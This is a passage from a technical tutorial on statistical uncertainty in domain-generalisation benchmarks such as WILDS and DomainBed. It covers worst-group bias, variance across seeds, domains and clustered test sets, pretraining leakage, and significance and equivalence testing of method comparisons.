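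Dividing the same test set into more groups makes the bias larger. Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 80% in every group and the test set has 10,000 examples. With four equal groups, each group's accuracy has an SE of 0.8 points, and the expected lowest group accuracy is 79.2%. With sixteen equal groups, each SE is 1.6 points, and the lowest of the 16 estimates is on average 1.77 SEs below the true accuracy, so the expected minimum is 77.2%.

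The bias shrinks when one group is clearly worse than the rest. With two groups, it is 0.56 SEs if they are equally good, 0.20 if their true accuracies differ by one SE, and 0.05 if they differ by two. It also shrinks when the groups' errors are positively correlated, for example when one seed gives a model that is worse on every group. If the errors of every pair of groups have correlation ρ, the bias for equally good groups is multiplied by √(1 − ρ).

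Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, estimated how much the best of 20 to 36 language-model prompts would appear to improve accuracy by chance if none were better than the original prompt. On three benchmarks, this chance gain was about three times as large for the worst group as for the whole test set. On their version of CivilComments, the best of 36 prompts raised worst-group accuracy by 1.9 points, less than the 2.7 points expected by chance. When they divided another benchmark's examples into ten random groups, the number of prompts with significant gains fell from 17 to zero.

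Worst-group accuracy can also understate an improvement. In one experiment, a prompt raised accuracy on Amharic, the worst of six languages, by 6.1 points. German then became the worst language, after a drop small enough to be due to chance, so worst-group accuracy rose by only 2.4 points. The gain in worst-group accuracy can never exceed the gain on the group that was initially worst, because the new minimum is at most that group's new accuracy.

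Marchenko and Somov also tried summaries that are less noisy than the minimum but still emphasise weak groups, such as the mean over the worst quarter of groups. In a second sample of test examples, differences in the minimum reappeared less often than differences in averaged measures.

### Averaging before or after taking the minimum

With several seeds and domains, a researcher can take the lowest domain accuracy in each run and then average over runs, or average each domain's accuracy over runs and then take the lowest. The two results can differ considerably. In this invented example, three runs are tested on two domains.

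| Seed | Domain A | Domain B | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 80 | 70 |
| 2 | 80 | 70 | 70 |
| 3 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Mean | 75 | 75 | 71.7 |

The mean of the minima, 71.7, estimates one trained model's accuracy on its own worst domain, so it suits someone who plans to train a single model and use it on both domains. The minimum of the means, 75, is the method's average accuracy on the domain where that average is lowest. This figure suits a researcher looking for a consistent weakness, though there is none here because both domains have the same average accuracy.

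The mean of the minima is never higher than the lowest domain mean, because the minimum in every run is at most the accuracy on the domain that is worst on average. The two figures are equal only if that domain has the lowest accuracy, or ties for it, in every run.

Koh and colleagues' detailed results show that they take the minimum in each run before averaging across runs. On FMoW, ERM's worst-region accuracy and its accuracy in Africa are both 32.3% (1.25), because Africa was the worst region in every run. On test images from the training years, Europe had the lowest mean accuracy, 58.4%, but the mean of the minima was 58.3%, so another region must have been worse in at least one run. On PovertyMap, the rural correlation averaged 0.46 and the mean of the minima was 0.45.

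The lowest group mean and the mean of each run's lowest group accuracy are also close on CivilComments, despite its 16 groups. For a version of Group DRO that balances the losses on toxic and non-toxic comments, the lowest group mean was 69.2%, for toxic comments that mention Christians. The mean of the five runs' minima was 69.1%, so in every run that group was the worst or within about a point of the worst. Several other groups had means only about three points higher and SDs above two points, so independent variation would have produced a larger difference. The groups' accuracies probably rise and fall together as the seed changes.

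DomainBed trains each PACS network on three of the four styles and tests it on the fourth. Each network has only one unseen style, so DomainBed can't find each network's lowest accuracy across unseen styles and average those minima. The lowest figure in a row of PACS results is instead the lowest of four means, each from a different set of networks.

### A worst-group gain larger than the noise

On CivilComments, Group DRO has a worst-group accuracy of 70.0 (2.0), compared with 56.0 (3.6) for ERM. With five seeds each, the SE of the difference is 1.8 points, and the 95% interval for the 14-point gain runs from 9.8 to 18.2. The choice of seeds cannot plausibly explain a gain of this size.

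However, the gain may have little to do with Group DRO's focus on the group with the highest loss. As a control, Koh and colleagues trained an ordinary model that saw toxic and non-toxic comments equally often. It achieved most of the improvement, reaching 69.2 (0.9), and the 95% interval for Group DRO's lead over it runs from −1.5 to 3.1 points.

Toxic comments are a minority of the training data, and models trained with ERM miss many of them. Training on a more balanced mixture makes a model predict "toxic" more often, which raises accuracy on toxic comments but lowers it somewhat on non-toxic ones. Marchenko and Somov found that the WILDS version of worst-group accuracy on this dataset mostly reflects how often a model predicts "toxic". They instead used balanced accuracy within each identity, which is the mean of the accuracies on toxic and non-toxic comments, so that a loss on one label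 offsets a gain on the other.

Group DRO's average accuracy on CivilComments is 89.9 (0.5), 2.3 points (95% interval 1.8 to 2.8) below ERM's. Average and worst-case accuracy therefore rank the methods in opposite orders, and seed noise explains neither result. Choosing between the methods means deciding how much missed toxic comments matter compared with harmless comments flagged by the model. The WILDS metric weights both errors equally, which Koh and colleagues acknowledge may not suit every moderation system.

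### How Amazon produces an SD of zero

Group DRO's result on Amazon, 53.3 (0.0), may overstate how closely the runs agree, because the metric is coarse. Each test reviewer contributes exactly 75 reviews, so accuracy for one reviewer can only change in steps of 1/75, or 1.33 points. A score of 53.3% means 40 of the 75 reviews were classified correctly.

Three runs per method with the following counts for the reviewer at the 10th percentile would reproduce all four results.

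| Method | Reported accuracy (SD) | Correct reviews out of 75 |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 53.8 (0.8) | 40, 40, 41 |
| Group DRO | 53.3 (0.0) | 40, 40, 40 |
| CORAL | 52.9 (0.8) | 39, 40, 40 |
| IRM | 52.4 (0.8) | 39, 39, 40 |

On this reconstruction, ERM's half-point lead over Group DRO comes from one extra correct review, for one reviewer, in one of three runs. Group DRO's average accuracy had an SD of 0.5 across runs, so its runs were not identical. But many individual predictions can change without moving the 10th percentile, which stays at 40 correct reviews as long as fewer than a tenth of reviewers score below 40 and more than a tenth score 40 or less.

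Having only 75 reviews per person also lowers the 10th percentile itself. Koh and colleagues calculated that if the model were equally accurate for everyone, chance alone would put the 10th percentile at 65.4%, compared with the average of 71.9%. The measured 10th percentile is much lower, at 53.8%, so accuracy does differ between reviewers. Because variances add, the noise accounts for little of the 18.1-point gap between the average and the 10th percentile. If both the real differences and the noise are roughly normal, the gap would still be about 17 points with unlimited reviews per person.

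### Rankings that depend on the summary

Most reversals are less clear than the one on CivilComments. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* reprints 2021 PACS results in which CORAL leads ERM on average. But ERM leads by 79.3% to 78.8% on sketches, the hardest style for both methods. In the 2020 results, cartoons are the hardest style for both, and CORAL leads on them by 1.3 points. The SEs on these styles are about a point, so three repetitions are too few to tell which method has the better worst case.

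In the same 2021 results, Group DRO averages 84.4%, slightly below Mixup (84.6%) and MLDG (84.9%). On its hardest style, Group DRO scores 78.3%, against 75.8% for Mixup and 76.6% for MLDG. This pattern might be expected from a method that concentrates on the worst training domain, but the figures were reprinted without standard errors, so it could be due to chance.

On FMoW, Group DRO's average accuracy is 1.6 points higher than CORAL's, with a 95% interval of 0.6 to 2.6 from three seeds each. In the worst region, Africa, CORAL's accuracy is 0.9 points higher, with an interval of −1.5 to 3.3. The second interval includes zero, so only the difference in average accuracy is clear. There was no particular reason to expect Group DRO to help in Africa, since Koh and colleagues used years, not regions, as its training domains.

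The spread of accuracy across domains can show unevenness without relying on a single domain. *DGSAM* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports it beside the average when testing a training method that seeks solutions where each domain's loss changes little under small changes to the weights. The spread does not measure uncertainty between runs. On PACS in 2020, ERM's average accuracies on the four styles had an SD of 9.2 points, ten times the SD of its overall average between repetitions. A method can reduce the spread by getting worse on photos, the easiest style, so a lower spread is an improvement only if accuracy on the harder styles does not fall.

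### From observed domains to unseen ones

Without assumptions about how domains arise, the worst accuracy among a few test domains gives only an upper limit on the worst accuracy possible in a new one. It is often taken as a guide to that worst case, which may be lower.

If new domains come at random from the same source as the test domains, and a finished model has been tested on k domains, the chance that its accuracy on the next one is lower than on all k is 1/(k + 1), ignoring ties. That is 20% after four domains and 2% after 48. At 95% confidence, the share of all domains with accuracy below the lowest observed could still be as high as 53% after four domains and 6% after 48. It takes 29 domains to bring this limit down to 10%. Extra seeds make the accuracy estimate for each tested domain more precise, but they do not increase k.

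Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, propose a target between the average and the worst case. They treat domains as random draws and consider how a model's risk, its expected loss, varies across them. For a chosen probability α, the α-quantile is the smallest value t such that

P(risk in a new domain ≤ t) ≥ α.

Training then aims to minimise t. Setting α to 1 gives the worst case, excluding domains with zero probability, and setting it to 0.5 gives the median. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) retains this formulation. The true distribution of risks is unknown, so the method fits a smooth curve to the risks in the training domains. The curve extends beyond the highest observed risk, which allows for test domains harder than any in training.

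Eastwood and colleagues tested the method on iWildCam, with 243 training cameras and 48 test cameras. The table shows losses, so lower figures are better.

| Method | Mean over cameras | 90% quantile | Worst camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.31 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
| IRM | 1.53 | 2.36 | 7.46 |
| Quantile method, α = 0.90 | 0.98 | 1.81 | 4.48 |
| Quantile method, α = 0.99 | 0.99 | 2.00 | 3.55 |

IRM is worse than ERM on average and on the worst camera but better at the 90% quantile. The two quantile models are almost equal on average, but the one trained for the more extreme quantile does better on the worst camera. On the WILDS molecule dataset, ERM had the lowest mean loss, 0.051, but its worst loss was 16.04. The quantile method with α = 0.99 had a mean loss of 0.053 and a worst loss of 7.16.

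Eastwood and colleagues conclude that progress in domain generalisation may have been "invisible through the lens of average performance". Their results show that averages can conceal large differences, but the evidence for better worst-case performance is weaker. They report losses without standard errors across seeds, and the last column for iWildCam depends on one camera per method. The molecule dataset has 43,793 test domains with an average of 3.6 molecules each, so its worst case may depend on a few molecules. They say that DomainBed's datasets, with four or six domains each, are too small to compare quantiles meaningfully, and they report averages for those datasets.

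The main dispute is over the assumption that domains are drawn at random. Eastwood and colleagues accept that it rarely holds, since hospitals share funders and suppliers, and that WILDS test domains tend to be harder than the training ones. Camelyon17's fifth hospital, for instance, was chosen deliberately. They suggest collecting data that fits the assumption, such as data from 100 randomly selected US hospitals, to train a model for use across all US hospitals. The guarantee would cover hospitals like those in the sample, but a new type of scanner could still invalidate it.

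In *Domain Generalisation via Imprecise Learning*, Singh, Chau and colleagues (2024) draw on earlier work in probability theory to argue that assuming a distribution over domains amounts to assuming that training and future data come from the same distribution. This is clear for average risk, because drawing a domain and then an example from it is the same as drawing from one large mixture. The objection applies less strongly to quantiles, which depend on how risk is divided between domains and not just on the mixture. Even so, it shows that the assumption removes much of the original problem.

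Singh and colleagues also question whether the developer should choose the summary. An engineer who trains a model on data from European hospitals may not know where doctors will use it. A cautious doctor may care about the worst case, while one who knows the local patients well may prefer the best average. Their method trains a model for a range of preferences between the average and the worst case, and the user picks one at deployment. If benchmark authors publish the accuracy of every run on every domain, readers can likewise choose whether to calculate an average, a minimum or a quantile.

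## Test examples and test domains, which seed error bars leave out

Koh and colleagues trained ERM on Camelyon17 ten times, and the mean accuracy has an SE of 2.0 points. With 10,000 runs, the SE would have been about 0.06, giving an almost exact estimate of ERM's average accuracy on the benchmark's 85,054 test patches. The extra runs would have revealed nothing more about how accurate ERM is on other slides from the fifth hospital, or at a sixth hospital, because every run is tested on the same patches.

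Results can differ between hospitals by far more than 2.0 points. ERM's averages at the fourth and fifth hospitals are 14.6 points apart, and Koh and colleagues warn that testing at a single new hospital might be insufficient.

### Domains and seeds in one formula

Suppose an experimenter trains S networks with different seeds and tests each of them on the same D unseen domains. Each accuracy differs from the overall mean for three reasons. The domain may be easy or hard for every network, the network may be better or worse than average everywhere, and a particular network may do unusually well or badly on a particular domain (the interaction). If the domains and seeds are independent random draws, the variance of the mean of all D × S accuracies is

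σ²_domain / D + σ²_seed / S + σ²_interaction / (D × S).

As S grows, the second and third terms shrink towards zero, but the first stays at σ²_domain / D. If the domain SD is 10 points and the seed and interaction SDs are 2 points each, four domains and three seeds give an SE of 5.2 points. Increasing the seeds to 100 lowers the SE only to 5.0, whereas 16 domains with three seeds lower it to 2.8.

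The domain term also includes variation from which examples happen to represent each domain, since all the runs share them. Jordan's correction for finite test sets removes a different kind of noise, the chance errors that vary from run to run.

DomainBed trains separate networks for each held-out domain, so the domains do not share seed effects, and the seed variance is also divided by D × S. The domain term stays the same.

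The formula describes the average over many domains. Accuracy in one new domain is harder to predict, because that domain will itself deviate from the average. Even without seed noise, the variance of the prediction error is σ²_domain × (1 + 1/D).

### The four styles of PACS

In the first DomainBed study, ERM scored 88.1% on art, 78.0% on cartoons, 97.8% on photos and 79.1% on sketches. (The study's detailed results give 77.9% for cartoons.) These four scores have an SD of 9.2 points, so the SE of their mean is 9.2 / √4, or 4.6 points. The SE across repetitions is only 0.5 points, and even an unlimited number of repetitions would reduce the 4.6 by only about 0.02.

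With four values, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 3.18, and the interval runs from 71% to just over 100%. The impossible upper limit is a sign that the normal approximation is crude here.

Most of this uncertainty is irrelevant to a comparison of two methods, because photos are easy and sketches are hard for both. The SE of the differences in their accuracy on each style is a better measure. The best earlier result that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz list for PACS, by Asadi and colleagues (2019), was 83.0% on art, 79.4% on cartoons, 96.8% on photos and 78.6% on sketches. The table compares ERM with that result and with two methods from the same study.

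| ERM's lead over | Art | Cartoon | Photo | Sketch | Mean | SE across styles | SE across repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asadi and colleagues | 5.1 | −1.4 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.4 | – |
| CORAL | 0.4 | −1.3 | 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Group DRO | 1.7 | −2.0 | −0.2 | 7.0 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 0.6 |

ERM's mean lead over the earlier result is 1.3 points with an SE of 1.4, and the 95% interval runs from −3.1 to 5.7. Nearly all of the lead comes from art, as the two methods are level on average across the other three styles. Treating the two sets of four accuracies as unrelated would have given an SE of 6.3 points.

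Even a clear lead would not have shown that ERM is the better training method. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that their ERM baseline did well on PACS because they used a larger network, strong data augmentation and careful tuning, and they say that competing methods might improve with the same techniques.

The other two rows show that domains do not always add uncertainty to a comparison. CORAL's differences from ERM vary between styles no more than noise between repetitions would produce, so there is no sign that its advantage depends on the style. Group DRO's differences vary much more: it trails ERM by 7.0 points on sketches, about six times the SE of that difference across repetitions, but leads on cartoons. Its average deficit therefore depends heavily on which styles the dataset includes.

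Researchers who evaluate language models pair results in the same way, by question instead of by style. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends reporting the question-by-question differences between models, with their SE. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, where a model that solves half has an SE of 4 points. Pairing two models' results and averaging over repeated answers lowers the SE of their difference to between 1 and 2 points.

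### Are the four styles a sample?

An SE across styles estimates how much the mean would vary if someone drew four new styles from the same population. But the styles in PACS were chosen deliberately, and it is unclear what population they could represent. A fifth style might be anything from watercolours to X-ray images. Any two held-out styles also share two of their three training styles, so the four results would not be fully independent even if the styles were random.

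Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation relies on a similar assumption. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz explain that it treats the training and test domains as draws from a "meta-distribution" over domains. They also doubt that some of the datasets are realistic, because the easiest way to classify cartoons in practice would be to collect and label a few.

If the assumption is false, the interval from −3.1 to 5.7 has no guaranteed coverage. It could be too narrow for a user whose images match none of the four styles, or too wide for one whose images are nearly all photographs. The same problem arises when researchers rank methods with a test over several datasets and apply the result to new ones.

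The results still support several claims about these four styles. ERM's average accuracy is 85.7%, with a standard error of 0.5 across repetitions of the whole procedure. Its published accuracy is higher than the earlier result on three styles and lower on cartoons. Its average lead of 1.3 points falls to 0.03 without art and rises to 2.2 without cartoons. These figures show that the lead is not a general improvement across the four styles, but they don't support any claim about a fifth.

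### 85,054 patches from ten slides

Test examples within a domain may not be independent. All of Camelyon17's test patches come from ten slides. Patches from one slide share a patient and a stain, so a network that misclassifies one is more likely to misclassify the others. Neighbouring patches can also share pixels, because Koh and colleagues cut squares 96 pixels wide at steps of 32 pixels.

If the patches were independent, an accuracy of 70.3% would have an SE of

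√(0.703 × 0.297 / 85,054) = 0.0016, or 0.16 points.

Now let ρ be the correlation between the errors on two patches from the same slide, and let each slide supply m patches. The variance is then larger by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

With about 8,505 patches per slide, even a small correlation greatly increases the SE. At ρ = 0.05 the factor is 426, which multiplies the SE by √426, or about 21, and raises it to 3.2 points. The 0.05 is an assumption, but not an extreme one. It corresponds to accuracy varying between slides with an SD of about 10 points, and dividing that SD by √10, for the 10 slides, gives the same SE of roughly 3 points.

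| Assumed correlation within a slide | SE, in points | Equivalent number of independent patches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | 85,054 |
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 8,949 |
| 0.01 | 1.5 | 989 |
| 0.05 | 3.2 | 200 |
| 0.10 | 4.6 | 100 |

Cutting twice as many patches from the same slides would leave the SE almost unchanged at 3.2, whereas using twice as many slides would lower it to 2.3. This calculation assumes that every slide contributes the same number of patches. In the real test set, slides with larger tumours contribute more, so a few slides have more influence on the average, which raises the SE further.

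This uncertainty adds to the variation between seeds. If the choice of slides contributes an SE of 3.2 points and the ten runs contribute 2.0, the SE of ERM's average accuracy on further slides from the fifth hospital is √(3.2² + 2.0²), or 3.8 points. The choice of slides may add less uncertainty to a comparison of two methods, since a slide that is hard for one is probably hard for the other. But the 95% interval for ERM's lead over CORAL, 4.1 to 17.5 points, still treats the ten slides as fixed.

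Clustering also affects evaluations of language models, which often include several answers to the same question or several versions of it. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for such evaluations, cites work showing that SEs that account for repeated sampling of the same question can be more than three times as large as the usual ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing (2026) that typical evaluations report SEs 40 to 60% too small, which would make the true values about 1.7 to 2.5 times those reported.

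### Resampling whole slides or domains

WILDS provides the slide each patch came from, so researchers can estimate the SE without assuming a value for ρ. They can bootstrap whole slides, drawing samples of ten slides at random with replacement and keeping all the patches from each slide. The SD of the accuracies over several thousand such samples estimates the SE.

Drawing individual patches instead would break up the clusters and give an SE close to 0.16 points again. For the same reason, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* resamples whole questions, keeping all the paraphrases of a question together.

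To compare two methods, a researcher scores both on each draw of slides and records the difference in accuracy. Drawing training runs at random as well adds the variation between seeds. To make a claim about new domains, the researcher has to draw whole domains, each with all of its examples.

The method works poorly with few clusters. A simple bootstrap gives an SE about 5% too small with ten equal clusters and 13% too small with four. Four domains also allow only 35 different resamples, so the ends of the interval are unreliable. Camelyon17 has one test hospital, so every draw is the same hospital and the estimated variance between hospitals is zero. Estimating the true variance requires data from more hospitals.

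The fourth hospital provides a second result, but the two results are a poor basis for an estimate. Checkpoint selection favours the fourth hospital, and the benchmark's designers chose the fifth for its distinctive appearance.

### Country folds and camera traps

Other WILDS datasets have more test domains, but their published SDs do not all measure the same variation.

| Dataset | Test domains | How the designers assigned them | What the published SD covers |
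|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | One hospital | Deliberately | Ten seeds |
| PovertyMap | Four or five countries in each of five folds | At random | Five folds, one seed in each |
| iWildCam | 48 cameras | At random | Three seeds |

PovertyMap covers 23 African countries. The dataset is small enough that Koh and colleagues could divide the countries into training, validation and test sets in five different ways, called folds. Each fold has 13 or 14 countries for training, four or five for validation and four or five for testing. They trained one network per fold and calculated the SD of the five results.

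ERM's score, the lower of its urban and rural correlations, is 0.45 with an SD of 0.06. That SD combines differences between countries with differences between seeds, which can't be separated with only one run per fold. Running a second seed in each fold would make this possible, because two runs on the same fold differ only through seed noise.

Koh and colleagues point out that this SD can make comparisons between methods look noisier than they are. Some folds are harder than others, so a method might have a large SD even if its results barely change with the seed. Group DRO scored 0.39 (0.06), 0.06 below ERM. Treating the two sets of five results as independent gives a 95% interval for ERM's lead of about −0.03 to 0.15. If the two methods' results had a correlation of 0.8 across folds, subtracting them fold by fold would give an interval of about 0.01 to 0.11, which excludes zero. Readers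 need the result for each fold to calculate this interval, and it is still approximate because the folds share training countries.

iWildCam comes closest to the random draws that the formula assumes. Its designers assigned cameras at random to training, validation and testing, so the 48 test cameras are a fair sample of the cameras in the collection. They may still differ from cameras in a new region or a different monitoring programme. ERM's SD of 1.3 points comes from three seeds on the same 48 cameras, so it leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of cameras, which a researcher could estimate by resampling them.

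That estimate would need care. Cameras in the full dataset have between 1 and 8,494 images, with a median of 194, so a few can dominate a score calculated over all images. Many images come from short bursts and are nearly identical. The main metric, macro F1, averages a score over species so that rare animals count as much as common ones. If a species appears at only one test camera, it will be missing from about 36% of the resamples, and in those the metric will average over a different set of species.

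### Resemblance to pretraining data

An average can be precise over both seeds and domains and still measure something other than what a network learned from the training domains. Most networks in these benchmarks start from a pretrained model, which may already recognise images like those in the test domain.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* by training a ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet's labelled photographs, in two ways. In one, they updated only the last layer, so the network kept its pretrained features. In the other, they updated the whole network, so the training domains could change those features. The table gives accuracy on PACS in percent. The last row gives a distance between each style and ImageNet, calculated from a separate network's features, with lower values meaning greater resemblance.

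| | Photo | Art | Cartoon | Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 97.7 | 71.8 | 53.8 | 45.9 |
| Whole network | 97.4 | 86.1 | 80.4 | 77.1 |
| Distance from ImageNet | 104 | 128 | 149 | 210 |

When the test images were photos, learning new features from art, cartoons and sketches brought no benefit. The benefit grew as the test style became less like ImageNet, reaching 31 points on sketches. On OfficeHome, a DomainBed dataset with 65 object classes in four styles, updating only the last layer gave a higher average than learning new features, 67.9 ± 0.2 against 65.5 ± 0.2. The error bars are small, but much of the accuracy evidently comes from ImageNet.

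Yu and colleagues treat this as leakage of information about the test domain. Another possible explanation is that training the whole network damages features that would have been useful in any new domain. The relationship with distance supports the leakage account, but imperfectly. OfficeHome's art is closer to ImageNet than its product pictures are, yet the product pictures gain slightly more from keeping the pretrained features.

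They recommend starting from random weights or from self-supervised pretraining, which uses images without category labels. With one self-supervised method, training the whole network was 14 points better on OfficeHome. That may partly reflect weaker pretrained features, since accuracy with only the last layer trained fell from 67.9% to 43.4%. They acknowledge that most real applications don't start from random weights, and that PACS is too small for training that way.

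They also recommend testing each trained network on several unseen domains, to limit tuning on the test domain. On three domains of NICO++, a dataset of objects in different surroundings, oracle selection raised average accuracy by 1.26 points when each domain had its own settings and by 0.72 points when all three shared the same settings. Testing each network on several domains would also let researchers estimate the seed and interaction terms of the variance formula separately.

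In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) studied the larger pretrained models that many recent methods use. They started with a version of CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images to give an image and its matching text similar lists of numbers. Before any further training, they measured how similar each test image was to a text naming its correct class. They then trained networks with various methods on five DomainBed datasets and compared accuracy on well-matched and poorly matched images.

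| Method | Well matched | Poorly matched | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 71.1 | 47.0 | 65.5 |
| MIRO with weight averaging | 84.1 | 57.2 | 77.7 |
| CLIPood | 84.7 | 57.1 | 78.1 |
| Trained on the test domain too | 91.0 | 75.8 | 86.8 |

MIRO and CLIPood both keep the network close to its pretrained state. CLIPood's accuracy is 27.6 points lower on poorly matched images than on well-matched ones, but not all of that drop comes from pretraining. Networks that also trained on examples from the test domain lose 15.2 points, so the poorly matched images are harder in themselves. Some are mislabelled, even though Teterwak and colleagues discarded the worst-matched images to remove wrong labels. The mix of classes also differs between the two groups. Comparing CLIPood with the networks that also trained on the test domain partly corrects for the extra difficulty. Its accuracy is 6.3 points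 lower than theirs on well-matched images and 18.7 points lower on poorly matched ones.

Teterwak and colleagues also found exact copies of some test images in the pretraining data. However, the presence of a similar image predicted accuracy less well than the match between image and class name, so removing duplicates would probably not remove the effect.

A method's average over all images depends on how many well-matched and poorly matched images the benchmark contains, and the ranking of methods can depend on this mix too. CLIPood leads MIRO with weight averaging by 0.4 points overall and by 0.6 on well-matched images, but trails by 0.1 on poorly matched ones. The results table has no error bars, so these small differences could be due to the seed. However, running more seeds would not change the mix of images behind the overall score.

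## Deciding whether one method beats another

A paper that proposes a method usually claims that the method beats earlier ones, and readers can test that claim if the results table includes standard errors (SEs). The 2020 and 2021 versions of DomainBed give different results. Unless another year is given, the figures below come from Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's 2020 table, with validation on the training domains.

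A t-test divides the difference between two means by its SE. Welch's version of the test allows the two methods to have different spreads. The multiplier for its confidence interval depends on the degrees of freedom,

df = (SE_A² + SE_B²)² / [ SE_A⁴/(n − 1) + SE_B⁴/(n − 1) ],

where n is the number of repetitions of each method. With three repetitions, two equal SEs give 4 degrees of freedom and a 95% multiplier of 2.78. If one SE is much larger than the other, the degrees of freedom fall towards 2 and the multiplier rises towards 4.30.

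| Dataset | Results | Difference | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | CORAL 86.0 ± 0.2, ERM 85.7 ± 0.5 | 0.3 | −1.6 to 2.2 | 0.6 |
| Office-Home | Mixup 69.0 ± 0.1, ERM 67.5 ± 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 to 3.5 | 0.09 |
| DomainNet | ERM 41.2 ± 0.2, Group DRO 33.7 ± 0.2 | 7.5 | 6.7 to 8.3 | 0.00001 |

The PACS result doesn't show which method is better, while Group DRO is clearly worse than ERM on DomainNet. The Office-Home result is harder to judge because Mixup, which trains on blends of images from different domains, leads ERM by almost three standard errors of the difference, yet the difference is not significant at the 5% level in a Welch test.

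An ordinary t-test, which assumes equal spreads, gives p = 0.04 for the same figures. Three repetitions are too few to tell whether the spreads are equal, because two methods with the same true spread would produce SEs that differ by a factor of five or more about 8% of the time. If these SEs came from the script that divides by n instead of n − 1, the p-values rise to 0.07 for the ordinary test and 0.13 for Welch's.

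### Overlapping error bars

Many readers skip the test and check whether the error bars overlap. On Office-Home, Mixup's bar runs from 68.9 to 69.1 and ERM's from 67.0 to 68.0. The bars are 0.9 points apart, but the difference between the methods may still be due to chance.

If two means each have an SE of s, the SE of their difference is √2 × s, or about 1.41s. Bars of one SE stop touching when the means are 2s apart, which is only 1.41 SEs of the difference, so the bars can be separate when the difference isn't significant. Bars that show 95% intervals can overlap even when the difference is significant. The table gives the p-value at which two bars of equal length just stop overlapping. Overlap would work as a 5% test only if every entry were 0.05.

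| Length of each bar | Three runs per method | Ten runs per method |
|---|---|---|
| One SE either side | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| One SD either side | 0.07 | 0.0003 |
| 95% interval | 0.004 | 0.005 |

Error bars of one SD are especially confusing because they don't shrink with more runs. On Camelyon17, ERM's bar spans 63.9 to 76.7 and CORAL's spans 51.8 to 67.2. The bars overlap by more than three points, even though ten runs of each method give p = 0.003 for the difference between them.

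### Fifty-six comparisons with ERM

DomainBed's table allows 56 comparisons with ERM, one for each of eight other methods on each of seven datasets. If no method differed from ERM, testing each comparison at the 5% level would still give about three significant differences on average (56 × 0.05 = 2.8). If the comparisons were also independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 94%.

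These tests are not independent, because all eight methods are compared with the same ERM result on each dataset. This doesn't change the expected number of false positives, but it makes them tend to occur together. If ERM's three repetitions on a dataset happen to score low, several methods will seem to beat it.

On Rotated MNIST, every method scores about 98% and most SEs round to 0.0, so a reader can't run Welch's test. Of the other 48 comparisons, six show a significant difference at the 5% level. DANN beats ERM on VLCS, a dataset of photographs from four collections, and ERM wins the other five. Enlarging the SEs to correct for dividing by n instead of n − 1 leaves four significant differences, all wins for ERM on DomainNet.

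The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of any false positive by dividing the significance level by the number of tests, here 0.05/56, or 0.0009. Only Group DRO's loss on DomainNet passes. With three repetitions, a difference has to reach about nine SEs to pass, even when both methods have the same spread. Holm's method, which is somewhat less strict, compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/56, the next with 0.05/55 and so on, stopping at the first failure. It gives the same result here.

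Repeating the experiment is a better check than using a stricter threshold. A comparison picked from 56 because it looked promising becomes a single planned test in the new runs. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran every combination from scratch for the 2021 version, which makes this check possible.

| Comparison with ERM | Lead in 2020 | p-value | Lead in 2021 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup on Office-Home | 1.5 | 0.09 | 1.6 | 0.02 |
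| DANN on VLCS | 1.3 | 0.04 | 1.1 | 0.12 |
| MLDG on Colored MNIST | −0.4 | 0.05 | 0.0 | 1 |
| Mixup on DomainNet | −1.6 | 0.006 | −1.7 | 0.0003 |
| Group DRO on DomainNet | −7.5 | 0.00001 | −7.6 | below 0.0001 |

Mixup probably beats ERM on Office-Home by about 1.5 points. DANN's lead on VLCS is plausible but unproven, and MLDG's small deficit disappeared. Ranking these three by the 2020 p-values alone would have given a different order.

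### Failing to find a difference

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded in 2020 that no method beat ERM "by a significant margin". In the 2021 version of their paper, they added that no improvement over ERM was significant in a t-test at the 5% level. Finding no significant difference doesn't show that the methods perform equally well, and the same applies to the comparison of ERM and Group DRO on Camelyon17.

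To show that two methods are nearly equal, a researcher can run an equivalence test. The researcher chooses in advance the largest difference that would be too small to matter, such as one point. The methods count as equivalent at the 5% level if the 90% confidence interval for their difference lies within that margin in both directions. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the test combines two one-sided 5% tests, one against each end of the margin.

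On PACS, the 90% interval for CORAL's lead over ERM is −1.0 to 1.6 points, so the results establish neither that the two methods differ nor that they are within one point of each other.

The average over all seven datasets is more informative, although DomainBed reports no SE for it. If the results on different datasets are independent, this SE can be estimated from the seven separate SEs, as for the four styles of PACS. The estimate is 0.13 for ERM, 0.15 for CORAL and 0.20 for the difference between them. Independence is a reasonable assumption for the randomness in training, since separate networks are trained for each dataset. The SE doesn't include uncertainty from the choice of datasets.

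| Method | Average lead over ERM | SE | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL | 0.2 | 0.20 | −0.3 to 0.6 |
| Mixup | 0.1 | 0.20 | −0.4 to 0.5 |
| MMD | −0.1 | 0.30 | −0.8 to 0.6 |
| MLDG | −0.2 | 0.21 | −0.7 to 0.3 |
| DANN | −0.6 | 0.24 | −1.1 to 0.0 |
| C-DANN | −0.9 | 0.29 | −1.6 to −0.1 |
| IRM | −0.9 | 0.38 | −1.9 to 0.0 |
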